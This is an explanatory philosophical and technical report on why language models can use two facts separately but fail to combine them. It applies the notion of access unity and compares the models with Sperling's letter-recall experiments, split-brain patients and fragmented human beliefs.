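# When language models cannot combine facts they can use separately: disunity of access or limited capacity?

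## The two kinds of failure and the idea of access unity

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Its answers draw partly on what it learned in training and partly on the prompt, the text that the user supplies. It can fail to use information from either source. It may state each of two facts correctly but still wrongly answer a question that requires both, and it may overlook a sentence in its prompt. In such cases the contents seem to lack what philosophers of mind call access unity, which two contents have when a subject can report them together and reason with them together.

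Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained several models on facts about invented characters. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. After training, the models could name a character's spouse and, when asked separately, the city where that spouse was born. But when they were asked new questions of the form "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" and told to give only the answer, they scored no better than chance. They did well when they could first write out the intermediate step, naming Hay before naming the city. These are called two-hop questions because answering them takes one fact to identify an entity and a second fact about that entity. Hay, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity.

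The other failure involves text in the model's prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last, and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, it did worse than with none when the right passage was in some middle positions.

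This dependence on where the needed information appears is called a position effect, and it has changed since 2023. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude showed no dip in performance for information in the middle of the input when the queries concerned structured facts about drugs and their targets, even when the input filled 97.5% of the model's maximum. Position still matters on other tasks. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5, on long United Nations reports. When the models had to pick the sentence that filled a gap, they made the most errors on gaps early in the text and fewer towards the end.

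### How a model gets at a fact

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list at every position in the text. The top layer uses the list at the last position to score every token that could come next. The layers' computations depend on the weights, which are numbers (billions in large models) that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model answers.

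Much of the work inside a layer is done separately at each position, but attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones. Without it, the model's processing of the word "spouse" in the question about Russ could not reflect whose spouse is meant. In the usual design, tokens cannot draw on later ones, so if a user puts thirty passages before the question, the question cannot influence how the model processes those passages.

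Attention also takes a lot of computation. The model compares every token with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This is one reason models have a context window, a maximum number of tokens they can process at once. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the window of GPT-5 as 400,000 tokens, of which 272,000 are for input. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the window at about 256,000 or more for many leading models. The standard version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that Liu and colleagues tested could take about 4,000. Attention can reach any fact inside the window, but the model may still fail to use it, as the Nobel Prize question illustrates.

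One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one output token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Within a single pass, information moves along the text and up through the layers, never back down. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that information can therefore travel at most as many steps in one pass as the model has layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than this, some of it has to wait for the next pass.

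The order of the steps matters for the question about Russ. A model that must answer immediately has to work out that the spouse is Hay and then look up where Hay was born, all in a single forward pass. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can work only if the first lookup happens before the layers that store the second fact. If the birthplace is stored in an early layer and the marriage in a late one, the model retrieves the name "Hay" too late to look up the birthplace. Combining facts this way, without writing out the intermediate steps, is called latent composition.

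The alternative is a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer and can then read back. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe it as the only way for a standard model to pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones. Once the model has written "Hay", that word enters the first layer on the next pass, like any other word in the text. The model then only has to answer where Hay was born, which it could already do.

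The two opening examples also differ in where the facts come from. The passage about the Nobel Prize is a prompt fact, meaning that it has a position in the text the model is reading, and attention can go to that position. Russ's marriage is a stored fact, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights. When Liu and colleagues withheld all the passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% using only stored facts, which they call its parametric memory. A stored fact has no position in the prompt, so a position effect in the strict sense can only concern prompt facts. Two-hop questions can involve either kind of fact, or both.

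### Access without a verdict on experience

The philosophical use of "access" goes back to Ned Block (1995), who argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that people use the word "consciousness" for two different things and confuse them. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. (Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, though he thinks report is often the best practical guide.) His example of experience without access is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. Block holds that the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it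 only at noon. For access without experience, he imagined a patient with damage to the visual cortex who has no experience of seeing what is in the blind part of the visual field, but to whom knowledge of it just comes. He did not know whether such cases exist.

Access, so defined, is a functional notion that depends on what a representation does within a system, so we can ask about it without first deciding whether the system feels anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) grants that access unity applies coherently even to a zombie, an imagined duplicate of a person that has no experience, although it holds that the notion loses some of its philosophical interest there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the internal workings of Claude models, also treats access consciousness as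 purely functional and takes no position on subjective experience. We can likewise discuss Russ and Hay without deciding whether language models are phenomenally conscious.

### What access unity requires

Bayne and Chalmers (2003) define access unity in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* A mental state is access-conscious if its content is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Two mental states with contents P and Q are access-unified if and only if the conjunction, P and Q, is available in the same way. Their example is a person who sees a book and feels a pain. This person can report each separately, but can also report both together and act on both by looking in the book for a remedy. Bayne and Chalmers distinguish access unity from phenomenal unity, which holds between two experiences when there is something it is like to have both together.

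Two states are access-unified if they can be used together, even if they never are. Most people have never combined the sight of a particular book with a particular pain, but the two are access-unified if they could. Bayne and Chalmers remark that conscious states are typically not accessed jointly, but are jointly accessible much more often. They take this emphasis on accessibility from Block's word "poised", which Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads as a kind of disposition. The idea is somewhat imprecise, since a person may need a minute to recall a half-forgotten fact, and one can argue about whether it was poised before then. A stored fact that a model states as soon as someone asks for it is an easier case, because it is natural to call it accessible even while the model is processing something else.

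Bayne and Chalmers defined access unity for the mental states of a conscious subject. Applying their definition to a language model means speaking of contents instead, and leaving aside whether the model has mental states in any fuller sense. Access is then disunified if each content is accessible by itself but their conjunction is not. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the separate questions about marriage and birthplace test whether each fact is accessible by itself. The two-hop question tests the conjunction somewhat indirectly, because it asks for a conclusion that follows from the two facts rather than for both facts together. A correct answer from a model that cannot have memorised it is good evidence that the facts were jointly available, but a wrong answer could have some other cause, such as trouble with the form of the question.

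The missed passage fits the definition less neatly. If a model cannot use the passage about the Nobel Prize when it is in the middle of the prompt, then the passage is not accessible in that prompt, and there is no pair of accessible contents that could fail to be unified. The model uses the same passage well when given nothing else to read, but the definition concerns what is available in a single situation. Position effects become candidates for disunity when a question needs two passages and the model can use either of them, in that same prompt, if asked about it separately. Otherwise, what looks like a failure to combine two facts may be a failure to find one of them.

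Bayne and Chalmers discuss the states that a subject has "at a time". The meaning is clear enough for a person looking at a book, but for a language model it could be a single forward pass or the whole period in which the model writes its answer. The models in the Russ experiment seem to lack joint access to the two facts within a single forward pass, but they often have it over the whole answer, since they give the right city when they use a chain of thought. The definition by itself does not settle which reading is right.

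### Three explanations

Suppose a model can access two contents but cannot use them together. The cause could be a partition, a division between two stores or processes that each hold contents the other cannot use, however small the load. It could be a capacity limit, in which case the failure comes from too much load or too little computation and eases when the load is reduced or computation is added. Or it could be a missing route, meaning that the model has never learned a process that takes both contents as inputs, although it has not reached a capacity limit. Only a partition would obviously make the system divided. But Bayne and Chalmers also count at least some capacity limits as breakdowns of access unity, those at an access bottleneck, which is a pathway that passes only a limited amount of information at a time.

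The example of Russ's spouse shows how hard it can be to tell the three explanations apart from the model's outputs alone. If there is a partition, the part of the network that produces "Hay" has no connection to the part that stores birthplaces, and extra layers or a shorter prompt would not help. If there is a capacity limit, the two lookups would succeed given more capacity, for example a few more layers after the first lookup. If there is a missing route, the model already has enough capacity, but training has taught it to look up Hay's birthplace only when the word "Hay" is in the text, not when it has just worked out the name internally. The success of the chain of thought is compatible with all three explanations, because writing "Hay" in the text carries the name across a partition, allows more computation through a second forward pass, and turns the rest of the task into a one-step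 question of a kind the model has already learned to answer.

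## The conceptual argument: does a capacity limit count as disunity?

The view that a capacity limit can break access unity comes from Bayne and Chalmers' argument against what they call the access unity thesis: necessarily, any set of access-conscious states a subject has at one time is access-unified.

An obvious objection to this thesis is that someone standing in a busy street has too many access-conscious states to report all their contents at once or reason from them all together. Bayne and Chalmers therefore also state a pairwise version, which requires only that any two of the states be access-unified. They concede that this version may not be much weaker. If P and Q are jointly accessible, their conjunction is the content of a further access-conscious state. The pairwise thesis then applies to that state together with a state whose content is R, and so on until all the contents are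 included. They do not need to settle whether the pairwise version is much weaker, because they think the thesis is false even for pairs of fairly simple states.

Bayne and Chalmers's argument relies on the access bottleneck. Suppose everything a person reports or reasons with has to pass through a pathway that holds five items at a time. If P and Q consist of four items each, either can get through alone, but the two together cannot. P and Q are then each accessible, but their conjunction is not. Since the thesis says that access unity holds necessarily, one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it. Bayne and Chalmers think their example would be coherent even if they had misread the experiment behind it. A claim about a particular person or language model also requires evidence that the bottleneck exists.

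### What Sperling's subjects could report

Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed five people cards of letters, or of letters and numbers, for a twentieth of a second. Observers in earlier experiments had insisted that they saw more than they could report. When Sperling asked his subjects to write down everything, they got about 4.3 symbols right on average, with little difference between cards of six symbols and cards of twelve. He then asked them to write only one row, indicated by a high, middle or low tone. The tone sounded just after the flash ended, so subjects could not know during the flash which row to look at.

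On cards with three rows of four symbols, subjects got about three of the four right in the row indicated by the tone. Sperling treated each answer as a random sample of what the subject had available and multiplied by three, so he estimated that an average of 9.1 of the 12 symbols were available when the tone sounded. Subjects who tried to report the whole card managed fewer than half that many. Bayne and Chalmers give slightly different figures, 3.3 letters for a single row and 4.5 for the whole card. The 3.3 figure matches another of Sperling's conditions, in which the tone came a twentieth of a second before the flash and subjects could look straight at the right row. The later tone is better evidence for Bayne and Chalmers's purposes, because subjects didn't yet know which row to report when they saw the card.

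*The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* explains that multiplying by the number of rows assumes people treat the rows equally. Some of Sperling's subjects instead gambled on one row when they expected a late tone. But gambling could not have produced the result. Someone who took in only the top row would report four symbols when the tone signaled that row and none otherwise, so the estimate for the whole card would be four.

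How general the effect is remains less clear. *The Representation of Orientation Semantics* also reports three experiments in which asking for one row brought no advantage, in line with several earlier studies. The effect also nearly disappeared when Sperling used cards that mixed letters and numbers, and the tone told subjects to write only the letters or only the numbers. They again had to write just four symbols, but the estimated total was only 0.2 of a symbol higher than in a full report. Subjects did much better when the four symbols formed a row than when they were scattered over two rows. How much fits through a bottleneck therefore seems to depend partly on how the person has to select it.

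Since the pairwise thesis concerns two contents, the most useful cards are those with two rows of four letters. Subjects got an average of 3.6 letters out of four (90%) right in the row indicated by the tone. They must therefore have got the entire row right at least 60% of the time, because every incomplete report misses at least one letter. Full reports averaged 4.4 letters, whereas they would have averaged 7.2 if both rows had been as available together as each was separately.

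Bayne and Chalmers allow another interpretation, on which subjects briefly have access to both rows together and reporting destroys this joint access. Another of Sperling's results counts against the simplest form of this idea. The tone indicated which row subjects should write first, and they then had to write the other row as well. They got only 69% of the first row right, compared with 90% when they had to write only that row. They had written nothing before the first row, so writing cannot explain the loss, and having to retain both rows was apparently enough to cause it.

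The extra symbols also fade quickly. When the tone came one second after the flash, subjects got 38% of the named row on the twelve-symbol cards, which implies that about 4.6 symbols were available, close to what they could report without the tone. By then the case is no longer one of disunity, because most of the missing symbols are not accessible even singly, so there are no longer two accessible rows that fail to combine.

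The failure also depends on how large the contents are. Subjects who reported both rows got letters from each, so one letter from the top row and one from the bottom row can go together. Only larger contents, such as whole rows, cannot be reported together. A bottleneck alone can even produce partial unity, which some philosophers have used to describe split-brain patients. In partial unity, A is unified with B and B with C, but A is not unified with C. Let A and C be the two rows, and let B be the pitch of the tone. A subject could presumably report the pitch along with either row, but could not report both rows in full. If a language model shows the same pattern with three facts, that alone does not make it a divided system.

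### How shallow is the failure?

Bayne and Chalmers call this kind of disunity relatively shallow, because it is compatible with phenomenal unity. A subject who has just seen one of Sperling's cards may experience every letter in detail, or only a hazy patch where each letter was. Either way, there is plausibly an experience of seeing the whole card that includes whatever the subject experiences of its parts. Bayne and Chalmers lean towards the detailed version, on which the subject experiences all the letters but can access only a few at a time. Block's "overflow" argument, which *Methodological issues in consciousness research* sets out, similarly uses Sperling's result to claim that we experience more than we can access. *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* describes this interpretation as still controversial, but the facts about joint access are the same whether or not it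 is right.

A disunity that is shallow in this sense could still result from a basic feature of how a system is built. Bayne and Chalmers think it plausible that access unity also fails in split-brain patients, which they attribute to a disconnection between access mechanisms. Their definition concerns what a subject can do with two contents and leaves the cause open, so a system with too narrow a channel and a system with a cut connection fall in the same category.

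The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead defines conscious states as access-unified when their contents are accessible to the same consuming systems, the processes that use them, such as speech or reasoning. By this definition the two rows on Sperling's card are unified, because the process that writes down the top row could have written down the bottom one instead. The encyclopedia uses a separate term, representational unity, for cases where a subject has the same direct access to the conjunction as to each part. So whether a capacity limit counts as disunity depends on the definition, and someone who prefers the encyclopedia's can accept all of Sperling's numbers and deny that they show any access disunity.

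### The door and the window

The philosopher Graham Peebles defended a position of this sort in 2021. He starts from the idea that having access to a content means having the ability to use it in speech, thought and action. On his account, two contents are access-unified when both are poised for use at the same functional point in a system, so that the subject has the two abilities jointly, even if the subject cannot exercise both at the same time.

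Peebles imagines sitting in a room where he can open the door and he can open the window, but they are too far apart for him to open both at once. He cannot whistle, so it is true that he can open the window or whistle only because he can open the window. But when he says that he can open the window or the door, he is describing two real abilities, even though he cannot use them simultaneously. Peebles thinks that Sperling's subjects are in the same position. They can report the top row and they can report the bottom row, but a limit further downstream prevents them from reporting both.

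One could object that a longer arm would let him reach both the door and the window, whereas nothing similar would help Sperling's subjects. Peebles replies that a larger processing capacity would help them, and that extending someone's capacity is no different in principle from extending an arm. This seems right, and it shows that Peebles is defending the unity of systems whose only problem is a capacity limit. His argument would not show that a system is unified if one of the contents never reaches the point where the other is available.

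Bayne and Chalmers could say that the subjects lack the ability to report both rows together. Peebles denies that there is any such further ability. If being able to exercise an ability were itself an ability, one would need another ability to exercise that one, and so on without end. He thinks the same problem arises for exercising two abilities together. Someone who can open the door and can also whistle has two abilities, he says, and no third ability to do both. Similarly, someone who owns a car and a bicycle does not own a third thing, a car-and-bicycle.

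The regress is a good reason not to treat "being able to exercise an ability" as an extra ability, but a much weaker reason to reject joint abilities. Playing a piano piece with both hands is an ordinary ability, and many beginners lack it even though they can play each hand's part separately. We can describe this ability without mentioning the exercise of any other, so the regress never starts. Joint abilities would be numerous, since ten things that a person can do singly yield 1,013 combinations of two or more. But the number is finite, and which combinations the person can manage is a matter of fact. Ownership is a poor comparison because owning a car doesn't normally prevent someone from also owning a bicycle.

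The analogy with the door and the window also leaves something out. Peebles could open the window, then walk across the room and open the door, so that both were open. Sperling's subjects cannot do the equivalent, because the second row fades while they deal with the first. They are more like someone in a room where opening either the door or the window jams the other. This person can open whichever they like but can never get a through draught, which requires both. Similarly, if a conclusion requires two premises together, a subject who can use either premise but never both will not reach it. Bayne and Chalmers's definition captures this difference, which a definition in terms of possessing two abilities misses.

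Peebles expects the complaint that his notion of unity is too thin. He answers that the availability of two contents at the same functional point is a substantive fact about a system, and this part of his reply still holds. Increasing output capacity will help the system combine two contents if they reach the same point and then compete for limited output, but not if they never reach the same point.

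Peebles's account needs a boundary between where contents are poised for use and where the limit applies, and this boundary can be hard to find. In Sperling's experiment, subjects who had to report both rows did worse even on the first row they reported, so the limit was not just on output. Peebles could still call the limit downstream, because the letters had been available a moment earlier. The boundary is even less clear in a language model, because the same stack of layers retrieves a stored fact and combines it with others.

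Both sides accept that Sperling's subjects can report either row but not both, so much of their disagreement is about what to call "unity". Bayne and Chalmers's definition is more useful for two-hop questions because it concerns whether a system can use two facts together. When a system fails to meet that definition, we should also ask, as Peebles does, whether both contents were available at a common point and only the next step failed.

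Peebles mentions a different response from the philosopher Christopher Hill, who suggests that a subject may be able to extract the gist of the whole display even when a bottleneck blocks the details. This would be a kind of joint access. People can do something similar. *Ensemble perception without phenomenal awareness of elements* reviews evidence that observers can accurately judge the average of a set of items, such as their average orientation, without conscious access to the individual items. But a gist loses details that reasoning often needs. The numbers 4 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 7, so someone who knows only the average cannot work out which pair it came from. Hill's suggestion may preserve the claim that subjects have some unified access to the card, but it does not give them access to both rows. Similarly, a language model might summarise a long document correctly but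 be unable to combine two particular sentences in it.

### Conjunction and inference

Answering a two-hop question requires drawing a conclusion from two facts, not just conjoining them, and people can miss a conclusion even when they have both premises in mind together. Suppose that no poet in a club swims and that every swimmer in the club cooks. If the club has any swimmers, some of its cooks are not poets. Someone can read both premises, repeat them together, and still say that nothing follows about cooks and poets. This person has access to the conjunction but does not see what follows from it. Bayne and Chalmers themselves remark that no subject's beliefs are closed under logical consequence, meaning that nobody believes everything their beliefs imply.

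A failure to infer R from P and Q therefore has at least two possible causes. The subject may lack joint access to P and Q, or may have it and still not work out R. To tell these apart, one can test the same kind of inference where joint access is not in doubt, for instance by putting the two facts next to each other in a short prompt. If a model can say where Russ's spouse was born just after reading about the marriage and the birthplace, it can handle questions of this form. If it then fails on a similar question about facts it learned in training, the cause is probably not a general inability to draw such inferences.

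Correct answers are ambiguous as well. Imagine two clerks in separate offices, one with a register of marriages and the other with a register of births. Asked where Russ's spouse was born, the first looks up Russ, writes "Hay" on a slip of paper and sends it to the second, who looks up Hay and answers "Showing". The answer is right, but neither clerk could report both facts. A correct answer to a two-hop question shows that the system can use one fact and then the other, which is slightly less than showing that their conjunction is available. A stricter test would ask whether two people's spouses were born in the same city, because the system would have to bring the two birthplaces together to compare them.

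Asking the model to state both facts would avoid the need for inference, but the model could finish using the first fact before turning to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notion of representational unity excludes a case that looks similar, in which a woman reports what she sees, then what she hears, and only then infers the conjunction. Whether a model has joint access to two facts it states in turn depends on the period over which one counts access.

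### Five tests

Together, these arguments suggest five tests for a failure to combine two contents. The list is original to this report, though most of it follows from points made by Bayne and Chalmers and by Peebles.

1. Can the system use each content by itself in the same circumstances?
2. Is the system unable to use the two together?
3. Does the failure ease with less load or more computation?
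4. Do particular pairs stay unjoined even when the load is trivial?
5. Do the two contents have separate users, so that one process can use only the first and another only the second?

A system that meets the first two conditions lacks access unity in Bayne and Chalmers's sense. The other three tests help to find the cause.

| Test | Capacity limit | Partition | Missing route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each content usable alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
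| Pair not usable together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eases with less load or more computation | Yes | No | No |
| Particular pairs unjoined at trivial load | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate users | No | Yes | No |

The tests all point to a capacity limit in the case of Sperling's cards. The tone came after the flash and indicated a random row, so the circumstances were the same for every row until it sounded. Subjects could report most of any one row but not two rows together. The failure eased as the load fell, and subjects had little trouble with cards of four symbols or fewer. There was no particular pair of rows that subjects could never join, and the same person wrote down whichever row the tone indicated.

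When he varied the length of the flash between 15 and 500 milliseconds, full reports did not get systematically better or worse. Seeing the card for longer did not help, because the subjects were short of something else. So a system that doesn't improve when given more of one resource may still have a capacity limit. Nor does an improvement prove that capacity was the problem. A chain of thought adds computation, but its success, as with Russ and Hay, fits all three explanations. It is more informative to add computation without writing out the intermediate step, or to reduce the load while leaving the question unchanged.

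A missing route, unlike a partition, involves no separate users; the beginner at the piano is a rough analogy. Further training should supply the route without connecting separate parts. But training might also build a connection across a partition, so improvement after training does not show whether the model had a missing route or a partition. It therefore helps to look for separate users directly. Separate users can still get some joint questions right, as the clerks do by passing a name between them.

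When we apply these tests to a language model, "load" can mean the number of sequential steps a task needs as well as the amount of information it involves. The facts about Russ and Hay are only a few words each, so together they would hardly strain a channel that limits the amount of information, as the one in Sperling's experiment seems to. But a single forward pass can have too few sequential steps to combine facts, however short they are. It is therefore useful to test the model on other pairs of facts that need the same number of steps. If it can combine those without writing anything out, it has enough layers for at least some questions of this form, and its failure on Russ and Hay needs a more specific explanation.

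## Evidence from people: divided brains and beliefs that are not put together

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, so that seizures cannot spread across it. The operation has little effect on everyday life. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne, 2008) reports that these split-brain patients can drive and hold down jobs, and that early researchers could find nothing wrong with their thinking. In the laboratory, however, they provide the clearest human cases of people who can use two pieces of information separately but not together.

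The experiments rely on the fact that each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. In Bayne's main example, researchers flash the word "key-ring" so that "key" falls on the left and "ring" on the right. Asked what she saw, the patient typically says only "ring", because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. But with her left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, she may pick out a picture of a key and ignore pictures of a ring and a key-ring. She can use each word in some way, but nothing she says or does suggests that she has seen both.

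Bayne and Chalmers once suggested that such a patient might experience both words together, while a bottleneck like the one in Sperling's experiment kept her from using the combination. Bayne later gave two reasons to doubt this. First, Sperling's subjects said they had seen more than they could report, but split-brain patients don't say this. Second, a bottleneck doesn't explain which responses go wrong, because saying "key" is no harder than saying "ring", and picking out a ring with the left hand is no harder than picking out a key.

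Tests with single items support him. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely. An experimenter touched one of the fingers of a blindfolded patient, TJ. She could indicate the spot with the thumb of the same hand in all 26 trials. When she had to show the matching spot on her other hand, she got only 4 of 30 right, fewer than the seven or eight expected from guessing. Locating a single touch demands very little capacity, so a capacity limit is an unlikely explanation.

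TJ's left hand also copied the experimenter's gestures correctly 9 times out of 9, but made the correct gesture in response to spoken instructions only 4 times out of 12. When the researchers put an object in that hand, she said she felt nothing there. The process that guides her left hand and the process that produces her speech seem to draw on different information, as one would expect from a partition with separate users.

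Another patient, NR, had to say whether the experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on his left and right. He was correct 4 times in 10, no better than guessing. This tests joint access more directly, because he had to compare the two numbers. But many of these tests had only a few trials. NR also named three of the five objects placed in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance. It is fairly clear that these patients are divided, but less clear how completely.

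### A centimetre of fibres

The fourth patient, BT, kept about a centimetre at the back of his corpus callosum. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. Earlier work, summarised in *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, had linked the disconnection mainly to cuts that include the back of the corpus callosum, while the effects of cuts at the front appeared only on specific tests. Since the rearmost section usually carries visual information, Bekir and colleagues expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides and to fail at most other tasks.

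Instead, he showed no disconnection. He matched touches across his hands in all 10 trials, compared the numbers of fingers correctly in 9 out of 10, and named four of the five objects in his left hand. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a brain-imaging study led by Tyler Santander, found that the activity of his two hemispheres was also fully integrated.

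So a connection can lose most of its fibres and still support joint access, at least for small contents. The bedside tests could not show whether BT would fail with larger contents, as someone with a bottleneck might. He was first tested almost six years after surgery, whereas the other patients were first tested between six months and just under three years after theirs. People with similar remnants who took such tests within about six months of surgery had shown some deficits. Bekir and colleagues suggest that BT's brain gradually rerouted information through the remaining fibres. If so, he regained joint access because a small surviving connection began carrying information that other connections used to carry.

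Some researchers doubt that even a complete cut divides people so sharply. Pinto and colleagues have reported patients who could respond with either hand to things on either side. Bekir and colleagues found that their three patients could not do this, and suspect that the earlier patients used cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces some behaviour that the other can perceive. The patient would then answer correctly, but the information would have travelled between the hemispheres outside the brain.

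### One stream of consciousness or two

The division leaves open what the patient experiences. On the two-streams view, each hemisphere supports its own stream of consciousness, and no experience in one stream is phenomenally unified with any in the other. Bayne sets out an argument for this view. If the patient experienced "key" and "ring" together, she would plausibly have an experience with both words as its content. She seems to have no such experience, so her experiences of the two words are not unified.

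Patients are less divided than this view predicts. Most can compare the relative size and motion of things on the two sides, though not their shape or colour. A patient known as N.G. could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right, but could not match a pattern she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left. She could compare things across the two sides but could not name those on the left, whereas another patient, L.B., could name them but not make the comparison. A single clean division between two self-contained systems would not easily explain these results.

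Defenders of two streams of consciousness can say that some information reaches both hemispheres, so each stream has its own copy of the same experience. Bayne objects that we normally distinguish experiences by their subject, content and time, so one person cannot have two identical experiences at once. Access does not raise this problem, since two clerks can each keep a copy of the same register without having joint access to anything that only one of them has.

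Michael Lockwood's alternative is partial unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who sees "tax" with one hemisphere and "able" with the other while feeling afraid. The operation leaves the deeper parts of the brain connected, and many researchers think emotion is based there. The fear could then be unified with the experience of each word, even though those two experiences are not unified with each other. This fits the mixed evidence well, but many philosophers doubt that anyone could have a partially unified consciousness, because they cannot conceive what it would be like. Elizabeth Schechter replies that the same reasoning would rule out two streams of consciousness, since no single point of view includes both. She still rejects partial unity, because she thinks that a split-brain patient contains two subjects and that a single experience cannot belong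 to both.

These objections are about experience, so they don't apply to partial unity of access. We don't have to imagine being in such a state to find out whether a system is in one.

Bayne defends the switch model, on which a split-brain patient has one stream of consciousness that alternates between the hemispheres. His main evidence comes from experiments by Jerre Levy and colleagues, who showed patients pictures made by joining the left half of one figure to the right half of another. Patients nearly always responded to just one half, and the hemisphere that did not respond gave no sign of having perceived anything or of disagreeing. Which half they responded to depended partly on whether they had to speak or point. Levy first inferred that both hemispheres were conscious of their halves, but later concluded that the required response shifted the patient's attention, and with it consciousness,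 to one side.

Evidence also suggests that the hemispheres still share some attention after the operation. A demanding task in one can interfere with performance in the other. Split-brain patients may therefore have both a partition and a capacity limit, with separate contents competing for a shared resource.

People with intact brains can also respond to only one half of a picture. Milner and Dunne showed ordinary people composite faces for a tenth of a second, with a white strip hiding the join. When they did not notice the mismatch, they reported one complete face. They too tended to favour the right half when they spoke and the left half when they responded with the left hand.

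The switch model also has difficulties. Patients rarely notice a sudden change in what they experience, and Bayne admits that he cannot fully explain this. Christopher Hill argues that competition for attention occurs mostly within each hemisphere, not between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the switch and two-streams models both treat the hemispheres as largely isolated, and disagree mainly about whether both are conscious at the same time.

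If Bayne is right, "key" and "ring" are never conscious at the same time, so we can't classify the case as one in which two simultaneous conscious contents fail to combine. But speech and the left hand would still draw on different information, which is enough to distinguish the patients from Sperling's subjects.

### Beliefs that guide different actions

People with intact brains can also have information that guides some of their behaviour but not the rest. Bayne describes a task in which three-year-olds sort cards by colour and are then told to sort by animal instead. They usually state the new rule correctly when asked, but keep sorting by colour.

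Adults do something similar with beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true, and Lewis explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about the street was in one fragment, the belief about the railway in another, and the belief that they were parallel in both. When he put all three together, he immediately decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

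Lewis's beliefs have the structure of partial unity, since his belief that the two were parallel was connected to each of the others. But nothing prevented him from bringing all three together, and he could state any of them if asked.

Stephen Stich described a more persistent kind of isolation in 1978. He observed that beliefs are inferentially promiscuous, meaning that almost any belief can combine with almost any other to produce a new one, but that the states inside a specialised process such as language comprehension cannot combine so freely. Suppose someone's brain uses a certain grammatical rule to understand sentences, and the person comes to believe that if the rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. The person will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the rule is available for understanding sentences but not for reasoning about linguistics.

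Stich's rule is inferentially isolated, but it is not a simple case of access disunity. The person cannot report the rule or reason from it at all, so the case does not involve two accessible contents that fail to combine. Lewis's beliefs, however, were all accessible, and any theory of them has to explain why he used a given belief in some situations and not in others.

### Specifying what a person can use, and when

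Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that a list of the information someone has cannot explain what they do unless it also specifies when that information is immediately available to them. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same entries, but only the second lets you quickly find out whose number you have. Human memory can also work in only one direction. In their example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. He immediately says that she is the person in 23-H when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but he cannot produce her name when someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H.

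Jack can answer only one of the two questions. We can't explain this by saying simply that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, or that he doesn't, because he should be able to answer both questions if he does and neither if he doesn't. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an access table, which lists the situations he may face and the information available to him in each.

To extend their example to a pair of beliefs, suppose Jack has also learned that there is a leak in 23-H and can recall this whether someone mentions the leak or the apartment.

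| What someone asks Jack | What he can use |
|---|---|
| Where does Beatrice Ogden live? | She lives in 23-H |
| Where is the leak? | It is in 23-H |
| Who lives in 23-H? | Nothing relevant |
| Who lives in the apartment with the leak? | The leak is in 23-H |
| Is the leak in Beatrice Ogden's apartment? | She lives in 23-H, and the leak is in 23-H |

Jack can state each fact when someone asks for it in the right way. He can also use the two together to answer the last question but not the fourth, although both questions depend on the same two facts. So there is no simple answer to whether the facts are access-unified for him, because their conjunction is available to him for only one of these purposes.

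The table also shows why he fails to name the person with the leak. He has to get from "23-H" to "Beatrice Ogden", and he cannot do this even when no other fact is involved (third row). He fails because he cannot recall one of the facts from the cue he has, not because he cannot combine the two. Someone who asked only the first, second and fourth questions would have missed this. To check that a person can use each fact alone, we therefore need to ask for it in the same direction as the combined question does.

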